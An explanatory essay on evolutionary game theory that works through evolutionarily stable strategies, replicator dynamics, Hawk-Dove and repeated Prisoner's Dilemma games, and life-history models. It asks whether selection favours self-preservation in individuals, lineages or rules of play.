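# When self-preservation is an evolutionarily stable strategy in repeated games

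## Evolutionarily stable strategies, replicator dynamics and repeated games

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread and which die out in a population where each player follows a fixed strategy. Players don't need to reason, unlike the rational individuals of classical game theory, who choose whichever strategy has the highest payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in their survey of the mathematics, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, that strategies with high payoffs become more common because players inherit, learn or copy them. The field's central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which does better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone plays it.

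Self-preservation is a plausible candidate for an evolutionarily stable strategy because whatever fails to last cannot compete later, but lasting longer does not ensure that evolution will favour it. A cautious animal may outlive its rivals and still leave fewer young, and a habit can spread through a population even though every individual that ever had it dies. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether what lasts is the individual player, its line of copies, or its rule of play. It also depends on whether players meet once or many times, since in a repeated game a player can react to what its partner did before.

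### The two conditions for an ESS

The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy came out of a puzzle about why animals hold back in fights. Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its side, even though males competing for mates and territory might be expected to fight as dangerously as they can. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection between groups could produce this restraint except in special circumstances, so they looked for an advantage to the individual. They imagined a population in which nearly all individuals play a strategy I (the resident) and asked whether a rare mutant playing J (the invader) would do better.

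Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff to a player of J who meets a player of I. Payoffs here measure fitness, meaning the expected contribution of a type to the later population, through its own survival and through its offspring or copies. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The second line deals with ties. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, derived it from average payoffs in a mixed population. Suppose that a small share ε of the population plays J, the rest play I, and players meet at random. Then

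fitness of I = (1 − ε) E(I, I) + ε E(I, J)

fitness of J = (1 − ε) E(J, I) + ε E(J, J).

When ε is tiny, almost every opponent is a resident, so the terms multiplied by 1 − ε determine which strategy earns more. If those terms are equal, the payoffs from the occasional meetings with invaders determine it. Maynard Smith and Price explained why this case matters in biology. Selection does not remove a mutant that earns the same payoff against residents as they earn against each other, so the mutant can become more common by chance until mutants regularly meet.

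An ESS must meet a stricter condition than a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of classical game theory. In a symmetric game like this one, I is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself, so that E(I, I) is at least as large as E(J, I) for every J. This condition allows ties, and it does not rule out a tied strategy spreading. For example, suppose two B players earn 1 each when they meet, and players in every other pairing earn 0. A population of A players is at a Nash equilibrium because a lone B player earns 0, like everyone else. But B spreads from any starting share, however small, because B players earn 1 when they meet each other and A players always earn 0.

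The neutrally stable strategy lies between the two concepts. No rare alternative does better than it, but some may do equally well and spread by chance. Its definition replaces the > in the last inequality of the ESS definition with ≥. This difference matters in at least one case in Maynard Smith and Price's results.

Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting rules, scoring a win as 60 points and a serious injury as −100. A Hawk always used dangerous tactics, while a Mouse never used them and fled as soon as its opponent did. A Bully attacked but backed down when the opponent fought back. A Retaliator fought harmlessly unless attacked and then hit back. A Prober-Retaliator behaved much the same, but it occasionally attacked first and kept attacking if the opponent did not hit back. Hawk was not an ESS, because in a population of Hawks a Hawk averaged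 −19.5 points and a Mouse averaged 19.5. Retaliator averaged 29.0 against its own kind, no other rule did better against it, and Maynard Smith and Price declared it an ESS.

However, Mouse and Retaliator each averaged 29.0 against both themselves and each other, because neither rule ever starts a dangerous fight. Under the two conditions, Retaliator is therefore only neutrally stable, and Mice can drift into the population. Prober-Retaliator averaged 26.9 against Retaliator but 56.7 against Mouse, so it does better than Retaliator once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent of the population. Maynard Smith and Price calculated this figure and pointed out that any real population includes young, old and sick animals that behave like Mice for reasons unconnected with their genes. Game theorists call it an indirect invasion when one strategy spreads by chance because it does equally well, and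 so allows another to do better.

Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, calls a strategy that meets the ESS definition only through the tie-breaking condition a "weak" ESS. The term can mislead, because a weak ESS still drives out every rare invader, unlike a strategy that is only neutrally stable.

### The replicator equation

The two conditions concern a population that already consists almost entirely of one type. They do not describe how a population changes when it starts from a different mixture. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described this change with an equation that later authors named the replicator equation.

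The derivation takes a few lines. Let n be the number of players of strategy A and N the size of the whole population. Suppose that the A players multiply at a rate r per head, and that the population as a whole multiplies at the average rate R. The share of A players is x = n/N. Differentiating this ratio gives

dx/dt = x (r − R).

A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its growth rate exceeds the population average. Taylor and Jonker measured this growth rate by the strategy's payoff. They had parents and offspring in mind, but noted that the same tendency arises when individuals switch to strategies that are doing well.

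Now let there be just two strategies, A and B. A player of A earns a against another A and b against a B. A player of B earns c against an A and d against another B. With random meetings, A players earn ax + b(1 − x) on average and B players earn cx + d(1 − x). The population average is a blend of these two figures, which means that A's lead over the average is 1 − x times its lead over B. Substituting this gives

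dx/dt = x (1 − x) [ (a − c) x + (b − d)(1 − x) ].

The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so the bracket determines the direction of change. It contains only two payoff differences. The advantage of playing A is a − c when one's partner plays A and b − d when one's partner plays B. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2016) likewise reduces the payoff table to two constants whose signs determine the outcome. Excluding exact ties, there are four combinations of signs. The names below follow *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019), which takes A to be the more cooperative strategy.

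| a − c | b − d | Outcome | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | B takes over from any mixture | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| positive | positive | A takes over from any mixture | Harmony Game |
| positive | negative | A takes over above a threshold share, B below it | Stag Hunt |
| negative | positive | A and B settle into a stable mixture | Hawk-Dove |

The threshold in a Stag Hunt and the mixture in a Hawk-Dove game lie at the same place in the algebra, the point where the bracket equals zero:

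x = (b − d) / [ (b − d) − (a − c) ].

The direction of movement around this point differs. In a Stag Hunt, the population moves away from it, so both pure populations are stable and the starting mixture determines which one emerges. A game can therefore have more than one ESS, and knowing that a strategy is stable does not explain how it became common.

### Hawk-Dove: a stable mixture

In a Hawk-Dove game, the population moves towards the balance point. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Two Hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win V or to be injured and lose C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A Dove gives way to a Hawk, so the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves share the resource and get V/2 each.

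Suppose that injury costs more than the resource is worth, so that C is greater than V. Let Hawk be strategy A in the formula above. Then a − c equals (V − C)/2, which is negative, and b − d equals V/2, which is positive. The balance point is

x = (V/2) / (C/2) = V/C.

With V = 20 and C = 100, one fifth of the population are Hawks at equilibrium. A Hawk's expected payoff is then 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 20 = 8, and a Dove's is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If Hawks become more common, they injure each other more often and their share falls, and if they become rarer, they find more Doves to exploit and their share rises.

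The same number solves the problem for a single player who randomises. Consider the strategy "play Hawk with probability V/C". Any strategy at all earns the same against it, so everything turns on the tie-breaking line. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works this out in full. Against an invader that plays Hawk with some other probability q, the resident strategy earns more than the invader earns against itself by

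(C/2) (V/C − q)².

The square is positive unless q equals V/C, so the randomising strategy is an ESS. Maynard Smith had already noted that a mixed ESS can describe either a population of fixed types in the right proportions or a population of identical individuals whose behaviour varies at random from one contest to the next. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a mixed ESS is the likely result whenever a contest is symmetric.

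An evolutionarily stable strategy is not necessarily the best one for the population. In the numerical example everyone averages 8 points, while a population of only Doves would average 10. An all-Dove population is not stable, because the first Hawk to appear in it would earn 20.

### How the static test relates to the dynamics

A rest point of the replicator equation is asymptotically stable if a population that starts close to it stays close and converges to it. Every ESS has this property. Taylor and Jonker proved this under a mild technical restriction, which Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) removed in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*.

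The proof starts from an equivalent definition: a mixture p is an ESS exactly when, in any population x close to p other than p itself, a player of p earns more than the population average, or E(p, x) > E(x, x). It then takes the product of the strategy shares in x, each raised to the power of its share in p. This product is largest only at x = p. Under the replicator equation, it changes at a rate equal to its current size times E(p, x) − E(x, x), which is positive near p. The product therefore keeps increasing, and a population that starts close enough to p converges to it.

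With two pure strategies, a point is dynamically stable exactly when it is an ESS, but with three, a dynamically stable point need not be an ESS. Taylor and Jonker constructed an example. Against strategies 1, 2 and 3, in that order, strategy 1 earns 2, 1 and 5; strategy 2 earns 5, 1 and 0; and strategy 3 earns 1, 4 and 3. The population has a rest point at shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, and it returns there after a small disturbance. But if a small group enters with 18 players of strategy 1 for every 17 of strategy 2, it averages slightly more in the disturbed population than a group with the resident proportions does, so the resident mixture is not an ESS.

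The group fails to take over because its players of strategy 2 earn much more than its players of strategy 1. This shifts the proportions inside the group, and the population spirals back to where it began. The group could exploit its advantage only if its richer members gave some of their gains to the poorer ones to keep the ratio at 18 to 17. Taylor and Jonker concluded that an ESS is secure even where types can exchange fitness in this way, while a point that is merely stable under the replicator equation is always vulnerable to some subgroup that acts together. This extra protection matters wherever relatives or copies of the same player can share what they earn.

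The link from ESS to dynamics also rests on some idealisations. It holds in continuous time, but a population that reproduces in separate generations can overshoot the equilibrium, and Taylor and Jonker gave an example of an ESS that is unstable for this reason. The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population that mixes completely. Adami and colleagues stress that chance can wipe out a strategy for good in a finite population.

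### Repeated games and Tit for Tat

So far each pair of players has met once. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs Robert Axelrod used, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields more whatever the partner does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so defection is the only ESS, although everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated.

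Repetition can change this. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The second round therefore takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who earns the same payoff in every round expects a total of that payoff times 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals the payoff divided by 1 − δ. When δ = 0.9, the expected total is ten times the payoff from one round. In this standard set-up, the game ends for both players at once, and neither can make it last longer.

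A strategy in a repeated game is a rule of play, a full instruction for what to do after every possible history. Always-defect (ALLD) is the simplest kind, since it ignores history altogether. Tit for Tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did in the round before. The expected totals at δ = 0.9 are these:

- Two TFT players cooperate throughout and get 3 × 10 = 30 each.
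- A TFT player who meets ALLD gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- An ALLD player who meets TFT gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + 9 = 14.
- Two ALLD players get 1 × 10 = 10 each.

With TFT as strategy A, a − c is 30 − 14 = 16 and b − d is 9 − 10 = −1. Repetition has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A population of TFT players resists ALLD, because a lone defector gets 14 where the residents get 30. A population of ALLD players resists TFT as well, though only just, since a lone TFT player gets 9 where the residents get 10. The threshold between the two lies at

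x = (−1) / (−1 − 16) = 1/17,

or just under 6 per cent. TFT spreads once its share exceeds this figure and dies out below it. The threshold is so low because a TFT player loses a single point when it meets a defector and gains a great deal when it meets its own kind.

The result depends heavily on δ. In a population of TFT players, TFT's advantage over ALLD is (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ), which is positive only if δ is above one half. At δ = 0.6 the threshold rises to one half, and at δ = 0.99 it drops to 1/197. Beating ALLD does not guarantee that TFT beats every other strategy, so a claim that a strategy is stable is always relative to the set of invaders checked. At δ = 0.6, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, defecting first, earns about 7.8 against TFT, while TFT earns only 7.5 against itself. At δ = 0.9 the alternating player does worse, earning about 26.3 against TFT compared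 with TFT's 30 against itself.

Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not evolutionarily stable on the strict definition, because a player who switches to always-cooperate (ALLC) in a TFT population earns the same payoff as the others. Writers often call TFT evolutionarily stable without qualification. The University of Michigan Ford School's profile *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* describes Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 result that way.

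| Total earned at δ = 0.9 | against TFT | against ALLD | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| by TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| by ALLD | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| by ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 |

TFT and ALLC each earn 30 whether they play themselves or each other, so the tie-breaking condition cannot separate them, and TFT is only neutrally stable against ALLC. As with Retaliator and Mouse, they tie because the strategy that would retaliate never has occasion to.

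The drift from TFT to ALLC does not show in the players' behavior, because everyone still cooperates in every round. But the rule that made defection unprofitable is being replaced by one that does not punish it. Suppose ALLC reaches a share m of the population and the rest still play TFT. Every resident gets 30, while a newly arrived defector gets 50m + 14(1 − m), which is more than 30 once m exceeds 4/9. ALLD can then invade a population that it could not have invaded before. Unused instructions can drift in any strategy, not only TFT, and this drift underlies the theorems that deny full evolutionary stability to strategies in ordinary repeated games.

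## What is preserved: the player, its copies or its rule of play

"Self-preservation" needs a closer definition before anyone can ask whether evolution favours it, because it can refer to an individual, a lineage or a rule of play. An individual preserves itself by acting to stay alive, as a hare does when it runs from a fox. A lineage is an individual together with the descendants or copies that carry the same heritable strategy, and it continues as long as its members keep leaving more. A rule of play is preserved if it keeps its share of the population when competing rules appear. These often go together, since a hare that dies before breeding leaves no young and one fewer animal plays its strategy. But a strategy can also be stable while the individuals that play it die young.

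Most Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter their home river, use up their reserves on the journey and on spawning, and die within weeks. Their lineage lasts because the energy that might have kept a parent alive produces more offspring when it goes into eggs.

A honeybee worker does not usually leave a lineage either, since she rarely lays eggs. She dies if she stings a mammal in defence of the hive. The inherited rule that made her behave this way lasts because the queen also carries it and passes it on. The same rule produces a queen or a worker, depending on how the colony feeds the larva. Counting the worker's years of life or her offspring would miss this. Van Cleve argues that the right measure is the success of a rare mutant gene's whole line of copies, which he calls invasion fitness or lineage fitness. He notes that this is equivalent to the biologist William Hamilton's inclusive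 fitness, which takes an individual's effects on its relatives into account.

A rule of play can also disappear while the players and their lineages do as well as before. For example, always-cooperate can replace Tit for Tat in a population by drift, even though no player dies earlier and players of both kinds leave equally many copies on average.

### Why "an ESS maintains itself" is true by definition

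An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) maintains itself by definition, in the sense that its share of the population recovers when a few invaders appear. This does not show how the players treat their own lives, because the two ESS conditions compare payoffs, and a payoff can come from a long life, many offspring or help to relatives.

The Hawk-Dove game can produce an ESS whose players regularly get killed. Suppose the loser of a fight between two Hawks dies and so loses 100 points of future reproduction. If the prize is worth 20 points, a population of Hawks is not stable. If the prize is worth 120, perhaps because the winner gets a whole season's matings, two Hawks expect (120 − 100)/2 = 10 points each, while a Dove who meets a Hawk gets 0. Hawk is then an ESS, even though every contest between Hawks kills one of them. A rare Dove would outlive most of its rivals, but its strategy would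 still die out.

### Self-preserving behaviour and the preference for survival

Self-preserving behaviour can evolve without a preference for survival. Economists define a preference as a ranking of the available options. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews models in which individuals inherit preferences, choose their behaviour accordingly, and leave more or fewer offspring as a result. In these models, selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they produce. One animal might run from a predator because it fears death, another because it dislikes sudden noises, and a third without having any preferences. If all three run on the same occasions, they do equally well, and selection favours none of them over the others.

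This limits even the most favourable result for self-interested preferences. Alger reports that in a large, randomly mixing population where nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a preference for maximising one's own fitness is evolutionarily stable against every preference except its "behavioral alikes". These are, roughly, preferences that would lead to a choice a fitness-maximiser would also be willing to make. The proof assumes that payoffs and preferences vary continuously with behaviour and that players can choose from a continuous range of strategies. Even then, the stable preference is for fitness rather than for staying alive, and maximising fitness can require dying, as it does for salmon that swim upstream to spawn.

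The result changes when players can see each other's preferences, because a visible preference can alter what the opponent does. Alger gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake. A person who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y gets

w(x, y) = (10 − y/2) x − x².

Two fitness-maximisers each choose a fishing effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them instead meets a spiteful mutant, which values its own payoff minus half of the other's, the mutant fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the fitness-maximiser cuts back to about 3.87 because there are fewer fish left to catch. The mutant earns about 16.02 and its opponent about 14.98. Spite can invade because the mutant earns slightly more than the 16 that fitness-maximisers earn against each other. Where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, some degree of altruism is stable instead.

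A preference for survival that opponents can see could do badly for the same reason. In a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 20 and an injury cost of 100, fitness-maximisers randomise when they play each other and average 8 points. A player known to care only about avoiding injury will always play Dove, so its opponents play Hawk and it earns nothing. A player known to be indifferent to injury will always play Hawk, so fitness-maximisers give way and it earns 20 points each time. When both types are rare, the reckless preference spreads and the cautious one disappears. The reckless player's advantage would vanish if opponents could not see its preference.

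Relatedness weakens the case for a purely self-regarding preference even when preferences are hidden. Let r be the probability that a rare mutant meets another mutant, which is above zero when relatives tend to interact. Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull found that the stable preference then puts weight 1 − r on a player's actual payoff and weight r on the payoff it would get if its partner behaved as it does. They named individuals with this preference *Homo moralis*. When r = 1, such a player cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma whatever it expects its partner to do, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. The preference that lasts is the one that does best for the line of copies, and it can lead a player to accept a loss.

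### The argument from survivorship

The belief that evolution must favour self-preservation often rests on a short argument:

1. What does not maintain itself disappears.
2. Whatever remains therefore maintains itself.
3. So selection favours self-preservation.

The opening premise holds only for things that nothing else maintains or replaces. A kind of thing can be permanently present even though none of its members lasts, if something keeps replacing them. Puddles do nothing to maintain themselves, but there are still puddles because it keeps raining. Similarly, a genetic disorder that kills its carriers in childhood can remain in a population because new mutations keep producing it.

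The second line moves from the fact that something survived to a claim about why. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, compare this to a single toss of a coin slightly biased towards heads. If it lands heads, nobody can tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. Likewise, a single lineage that acquired a useful trait and then lasted a long time might have lasted without the trait. With many lineages, one can check whether those with the trait last longer than those without it.

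Even when survival isn't luck, its cause may lie at another level. Suppose grey squirrels forage better than red squirrels and drive them to extinction. Hermida and Okasha point out that the grey species persisted because individual grey squirrels outcompeted individual red ones. No property of the species as a whole was selected because it makes species last.

The largest gap is in the third line, where "itself" changes meaning. The first two lines are plausible only as statements about lineages or rules of play, because every individual, however careful, disappears over any long stretch of evolution. But the conclusion usually means that individuals will act to stay alive.

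Using one meaning of "itself" throughout corrects the error but leaves a much weaker conclusion. If "itself" means the rule of play, the argument shows that selection favours rules that keep their share, which restates the definition of stability. If it means the individual, the argument shows that everyone now alive has avoided death so far, but not that they will leave more copies than those who took risks. A conclusion about self-preserving behaviour requires the further premise that staying alive increases the number of copies. That premise is often true, but logic alone cannot establish it because it depends on the species and its circumstances.

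### Selection by persistence alone

One way to defend the argument is to deny that selection needs copies. In a collection of things that do not reproduce, the more durable ones make up a growing share of what is left as time passes. Here the individual itself is preserved, so "preservation" keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

Richard Dawkins called this process "survival of the stable" in *The Selfish Gene*. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, argue that it operates on everything from snowflakes to religious beliefs, and that ordinary natural selection is a special case of it. They count Frédéric Bouchard, who wrote about how lineages persist through time, among the few theorists who have treated it as important.

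The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle developed the idea to defend the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's proposal that life on Earth keeps the planet habitable by regulating its environment. Biologists had objected that the biosphere has no offspring, so natural selection could not have given it adaptations. The standard account of natural selection, which Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, requires individuals that vary, variants that differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring that resemble their parents. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) proposes to count differential persistence alongside differential reproduction, since a type can become more common when its rivals vanish as well as when it multiplies. He also proposes to treat a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance.

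Doolittle gives the example of a clone, meaning a single cell and all its descendants. A clone does not reproduce, because any new cells are part of the same clone, but some clones can last longer than others. Suppose a mutation makes the cells of one clone differ from one another in the temperature at which they grow best. At a constant temperature this is a handicap, since many of the cells are unsuited to it. If the temperature fluctuates, the varied clone may outlast the uniform ones. I think this example supports the idea that persistence can be selected for, but not the conclusion that individuals will protect themselves. The clone lasts because it keeps producing different cells, and many of those cells do badly under any given conditions.

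Hermida and Okasha accept that persistence alone can count as natural selection, provided there is a population of things that vary. Okasha was more skeptical in 2006, when, according to Toman and Flegr, he called the process weak and thought it unable to produce interesting adaptations. Without reproduction, selection can still explain only why a trait stays or becomes common, not how anything came to have it.

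Hermida and Okasha use an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A school class may be full of good musicians because it admits only children who pass a music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, but not how any of them learned to play.

Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, simulated this kind of filtering. Each run began with 500 individuals divided among a fixed number of species, which could help or harm each other. Individuals reproduced and died, but no new species could arise, and the ecosystem as a whole had no offspring. Across 1,000 runs, the average population and diversity of the surviving ecosystems rose over time, because ecosystems with small populations were more likely to die out by chance and drop out of the average. Arthur and Nicholson conclude that this kind of explanation has little power, because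 it amounts to saying that lasting systems have whatever properties let them last.

### What persistence can and cannot build

Sorting by persistence can fill a collection with durable objects without making new arrivals any more durable. Suppose that 100 fragile objects, which last one year on average, and 100 durable ones, which last ten, arrive every year. The collection settles at about 100 fragile objects and 1,000 durable ones, so about 91 per cent of it is durable. But half of next year's arrivals will still be fragile, because the objects already there don't affect what arrives. If the objects copied themselves, the successful ones would also affect what arrived next.

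Toman and Flegr call this missing element amplification, and it matters most for traits that need many steps. Suppose a complex defence requires three independent changes, each occurring in one new object in a thousand. Without copying, only one new object in a billion has all three. Copying lets the first useful change spread through the population, so that the next one arises in an individual that already has it. A long-lived object could also collect changes one at a time, but they argue that this would usually take far longer than its lifetime. They conclude that sorting can produce traits that need one or two changes, but not an organ like the eye.

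Sorting can still preserve traits that selection has already produced. Toman and Flegr suggest that sexual reproduction may be an example. It puts the individual at a disadvantage, but it maintains genetic variety, which helps a species survive when conditions change. Lineages that return to asexual reproduction may do well for a while and then go extinct, so lineages that cannot easily return would accumulate over time. Mammals are one such lineage, because their embryos need certain genes from each parent. This hypothesis about why sex lasts again concerns the lineage, since sex is a disadvantage to the individual.

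These limits create a dilemma for the survivorship argument. Sorting without copies favours things that last, but it is unlikely to build elaborate self-protection, such as the ability to recognise and escape a predator. Selection with copies can build such abilities, but it no longer rewards lasting as such. Toman and Flegr say that things that copy themselves compete for the largest difference between the rate at which copies appear and the rate at which they expire. Individuals that neglect their own maintenance and put most of their resources into reproduction can easily win this contest.

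*How Information Evolves* (2026) argues that differences in persistence lead to selection-like dynamics when random assembly keeps replenishing a population of patterns. If lasting patterns are more often available as material for new ones, they influence later patterns without being copied whole. That would supply some of the amplification that persistence alone lacks, but it also brings back a loose kind of inheritance.

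In *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, Lenton (2025) agrees that sorting alone does not explain why a system tends to acquire properties that help it persist. He looks for the explanation in systems that keep some "memory" of their past states. When Arthur and Nicholson allowed mutation in their simulation, population and diversity rose on average during a run, and upheavals became rarer. Each upheaval destroyed the dominant group of species, and a new group formed from the survivors and their mutants. A larger ecosystem held more rare species to draw on, so the next dominant group tended to be larger and harder to disrupt.

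This is more than filtering, but Arthur and Nicholson list Darwinian selection, with inheritance and competition, among its requirements. It is also the ecosystem that becomes more durable, while its dominant species are repeatedly displaced.

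## When staying alive is worth its cost in offspring

Staying alive helps a strategy spread only if the surviving individual adds more to later generations than the offspring it gave up to survive would have. Ecologists have studied this trade-off closely in plants. An annual plant uses all its resources to produce one crop of seeds and then dies, while a perennial keeps some in reserve, survives the winter and flowers again.

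### Cole's puzzle and its solution

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole noticed that a perennial's survival seemed to be worth almost nothing. The teaching exercise *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020) illustrates his argument. An annual that leaves 11 offspring multiplies elevenfold each year. So does a perennial that leaves 10 offspring a year and never dies, because the parent and its 10 young make 11. Immortality is therefore worth one extra offspring a year, and by this reasoning almost every species should breed once and die, but few do. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of semelparity (breeding only once) in about 5,000 of the million or so named animal species.

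Cole's calculation assumes that every seed survives to breed. Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, dropped this assumption. Let B_a and B_p be the number of offspring that an annual and a perennial produce each year. Let C be the chance that a newborn survives its first year, and P the chance that an adult perennial survives to the next. If both types start breeding at one year old, their numbers multiply each year by

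annual: B_a C

perennial: B_p C + P.

The perennial grows faster when B_p C + P is greater than B_a C, which rearranges to

P / C > B_a − B_p.

The left-hand side is the value of the perennial's survival, measured in newborns. The right-hand side is the number of extra offspring the annual produces by not preserving itself.

Suppose an adult has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year (P = 0.8). If only one seed in a thousand survives (C = 0.001), P/C is 800. A perennial with 500 seeds then multiplies by 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 a year, and an annual needs 1,300 seeds to grow as fast. But if newborns survive as well as adults (C = 0.8), P/C is 1. A perennial with 10 offspring then multiplies by 8 + 0.8 = 8.8 a year, and an annual needs only 11 offspring to grow as fast.

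A surviving parent is worth fewer newborns when copying is reliable, and producing that many newborns is easier when copying takes few resources. Where both conditions hold, as they may for software, an individual's own survival is worth very little.

Most organisms can also divide their resources between breeding and survival. The model in *Life History Trade-Offs* lets an organism devote a share E of its resources to reproduction. Its offspring fall to E times the maximum B, and its chance of survival becomes P(1 − E^z), where the exponent z describes how the cost of reproduction rises with effort. Each year its numbers multiply by

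E B C + P(1 − E^z).

With z = 2, a little reproduction barely reduces survival, but the last few seeds reduce it a lot. Growth is then fastest at E = BC/(2P). If BC and P are both 0.8, the best strategy puts half its resources into reproduction, and the population just holds steady. If BC doubles to 1.6, the best strategy is to put everything into reproduction and die. With z below 1, each seed reduces survival less than the one before. Any population that can sustain itself then does best by breeding once.

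The evidence from animals fits the Charnov-Schaffer condition fairly well, although researchers have tested explanations of semelparity against family trees in only four groups: marsupials, salmon and their relatives, earwigs, and spiders. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, these tests support poor survival after breeding as the explanation in groups where females breed once. The main dangers are long breeding migrations and harsh seasons with little food. Male chinook salmon that do not migrate can breed repeatedly, and some hatchery-raised males have recovered to spawn a second or third time.

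Species in which only the males breed once don't fit this explanation. In some small Australian marsupials, every male in the population dies at about eleven and a half months, at the end of a season spent mating repeatedly without eating or sleeping. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez attribute this to competition to fertilise females rather than to outside danger. In terms of the condition, a male that held back would lose many offspring, so even a good chance of surviving might not make up for the loss.

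Bad years can make adult survival more valuable than it looks from averages. Suppose an annual multiplies by 4 in a good year and by 0.1 in a bad one. A perennial with half as many offspring and adult survival P = 0.8 multiplies by 2.8 and 0.85. The annual has the higher average (2.05 against 1.825), but after one good and one bad year its population is 0.4 times its original size, while the perennial's is 2.38 times. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez trace this argument to a model by Murphy, in which a year that kills all the young can wipe out a type that breeds once but not one whose adults live to breed again. In a later model by Orzack and Tuljapurkar, variation in adult survival instead favours breeding once.

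### How crowding changes the condition

A population that multiplies by 8.8 every year soon runs out of room. The value of survival then depends on whether crowding kills newborns or adults.

Suppose crowding kills newborns and the population consists of annuals with 11 offspring each. The population is stable when one of the 11 survives, so newborn survival, C, falls from 0.8 to 1/11. A rare perennial with 10 offspring a year and adult survival P = 0.8 now multiplies by 10/11 + 0.8, or about 1.71, each year and spreads, although it only tied with the annual when there was plenty of room. Once perennials have taken over, the population is stable when 10C + 0.8 = 1, so C = 0.02. An annual would then need 50 offspring to match them, which equals the perennial's expected lifetime output of 10 young a year for an average of five years.

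Argasinski and Broom (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, derive the same result in continuous time. In their model each newborn tries one nest site at random and dies if another animal already occupies it. Adults produce newborns at a rate b and die at a rate d, so an adult lives for 1/d units of time on average and produces b/d newborns. When residents hold steady, one newborn survives for every adult that dies, which makes a newborn's chance of survival d/b. A rare mutant with rates b′ and d′ therefore grows at the rate

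b′(d/b) − d′,

which is positive exactly when b′/d′ is greater than b/d. Selection favours the strategy that produces the most newborns per adult death. Halving the death rate is worth up to half the birth rate, and a longer life has no value apart from the extra newborns.

If crowding instead kills adults, and kills them at the same rate whatever their strategy, the extra deaths cancel out of the comparison. The strategy with the largest b − d then wins, as it would with unlimited room. The two kinds of crowding can favour opposite attitudes to risk, as these invented strategies show:

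| Strategy | Birth rate b | Death rate d | Newborns per lifetime, b/d | Growth rate with unlimited room, b − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Reckless | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 3.6 |

Cautious wins if crowding kills newborns, and Reckless wins if it kills adults.

If Cautious is absent, Moderate and Reckless tie under newborn crowding, because each produces 10 newborns per lifetime. But Argasinski and Broom show that the shorter-lived strategy grows faster while the population still contains a poorer competitor than either. Suppose poorer competitors leave enough room for one newborn in eight to survive. Moderate then grows at 2/8 − 0.2 = 0.05 and Reckless at 4/8 − 0.4 = 0.1. Mutation keeps supplying poorer competitors, so Reckless tends to gain on Moderate.

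Reckless gains because its births more than replace the adults it loses. Argasinski and Broom point out that no altruism is involved, though adults may seem to be dying to make room for the young. A newborn of any strategy can take the empty site.

### Games with separate payoffs for births and deaths

The standard Hawk-Dove game subtracts the cost of injury from the value of the prize, as though both came in the same units. This hides the effect of crowding, which changes how many newborns a life is worth. In *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game*, Argasinski and Broom (2013) therefore give each player two payoffs, one for births and one for deaths. They also add deaths from causes outside the game, because only Hawks die in fights and Doves would otherwise be immortal.

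*Instant cost and delayed reward* (Argasinski, Rudnicki and Szczelina, 2026) uses a simple version of this game. The winner of a contest produces F newborns, and the loser of a fight between Hawks dies with probability k. Each Hawk in such a fight therefore produces F/2 newborns on average and dies with probability k/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove produces F newborns without risk, and two Doves that meet average F/2 each.

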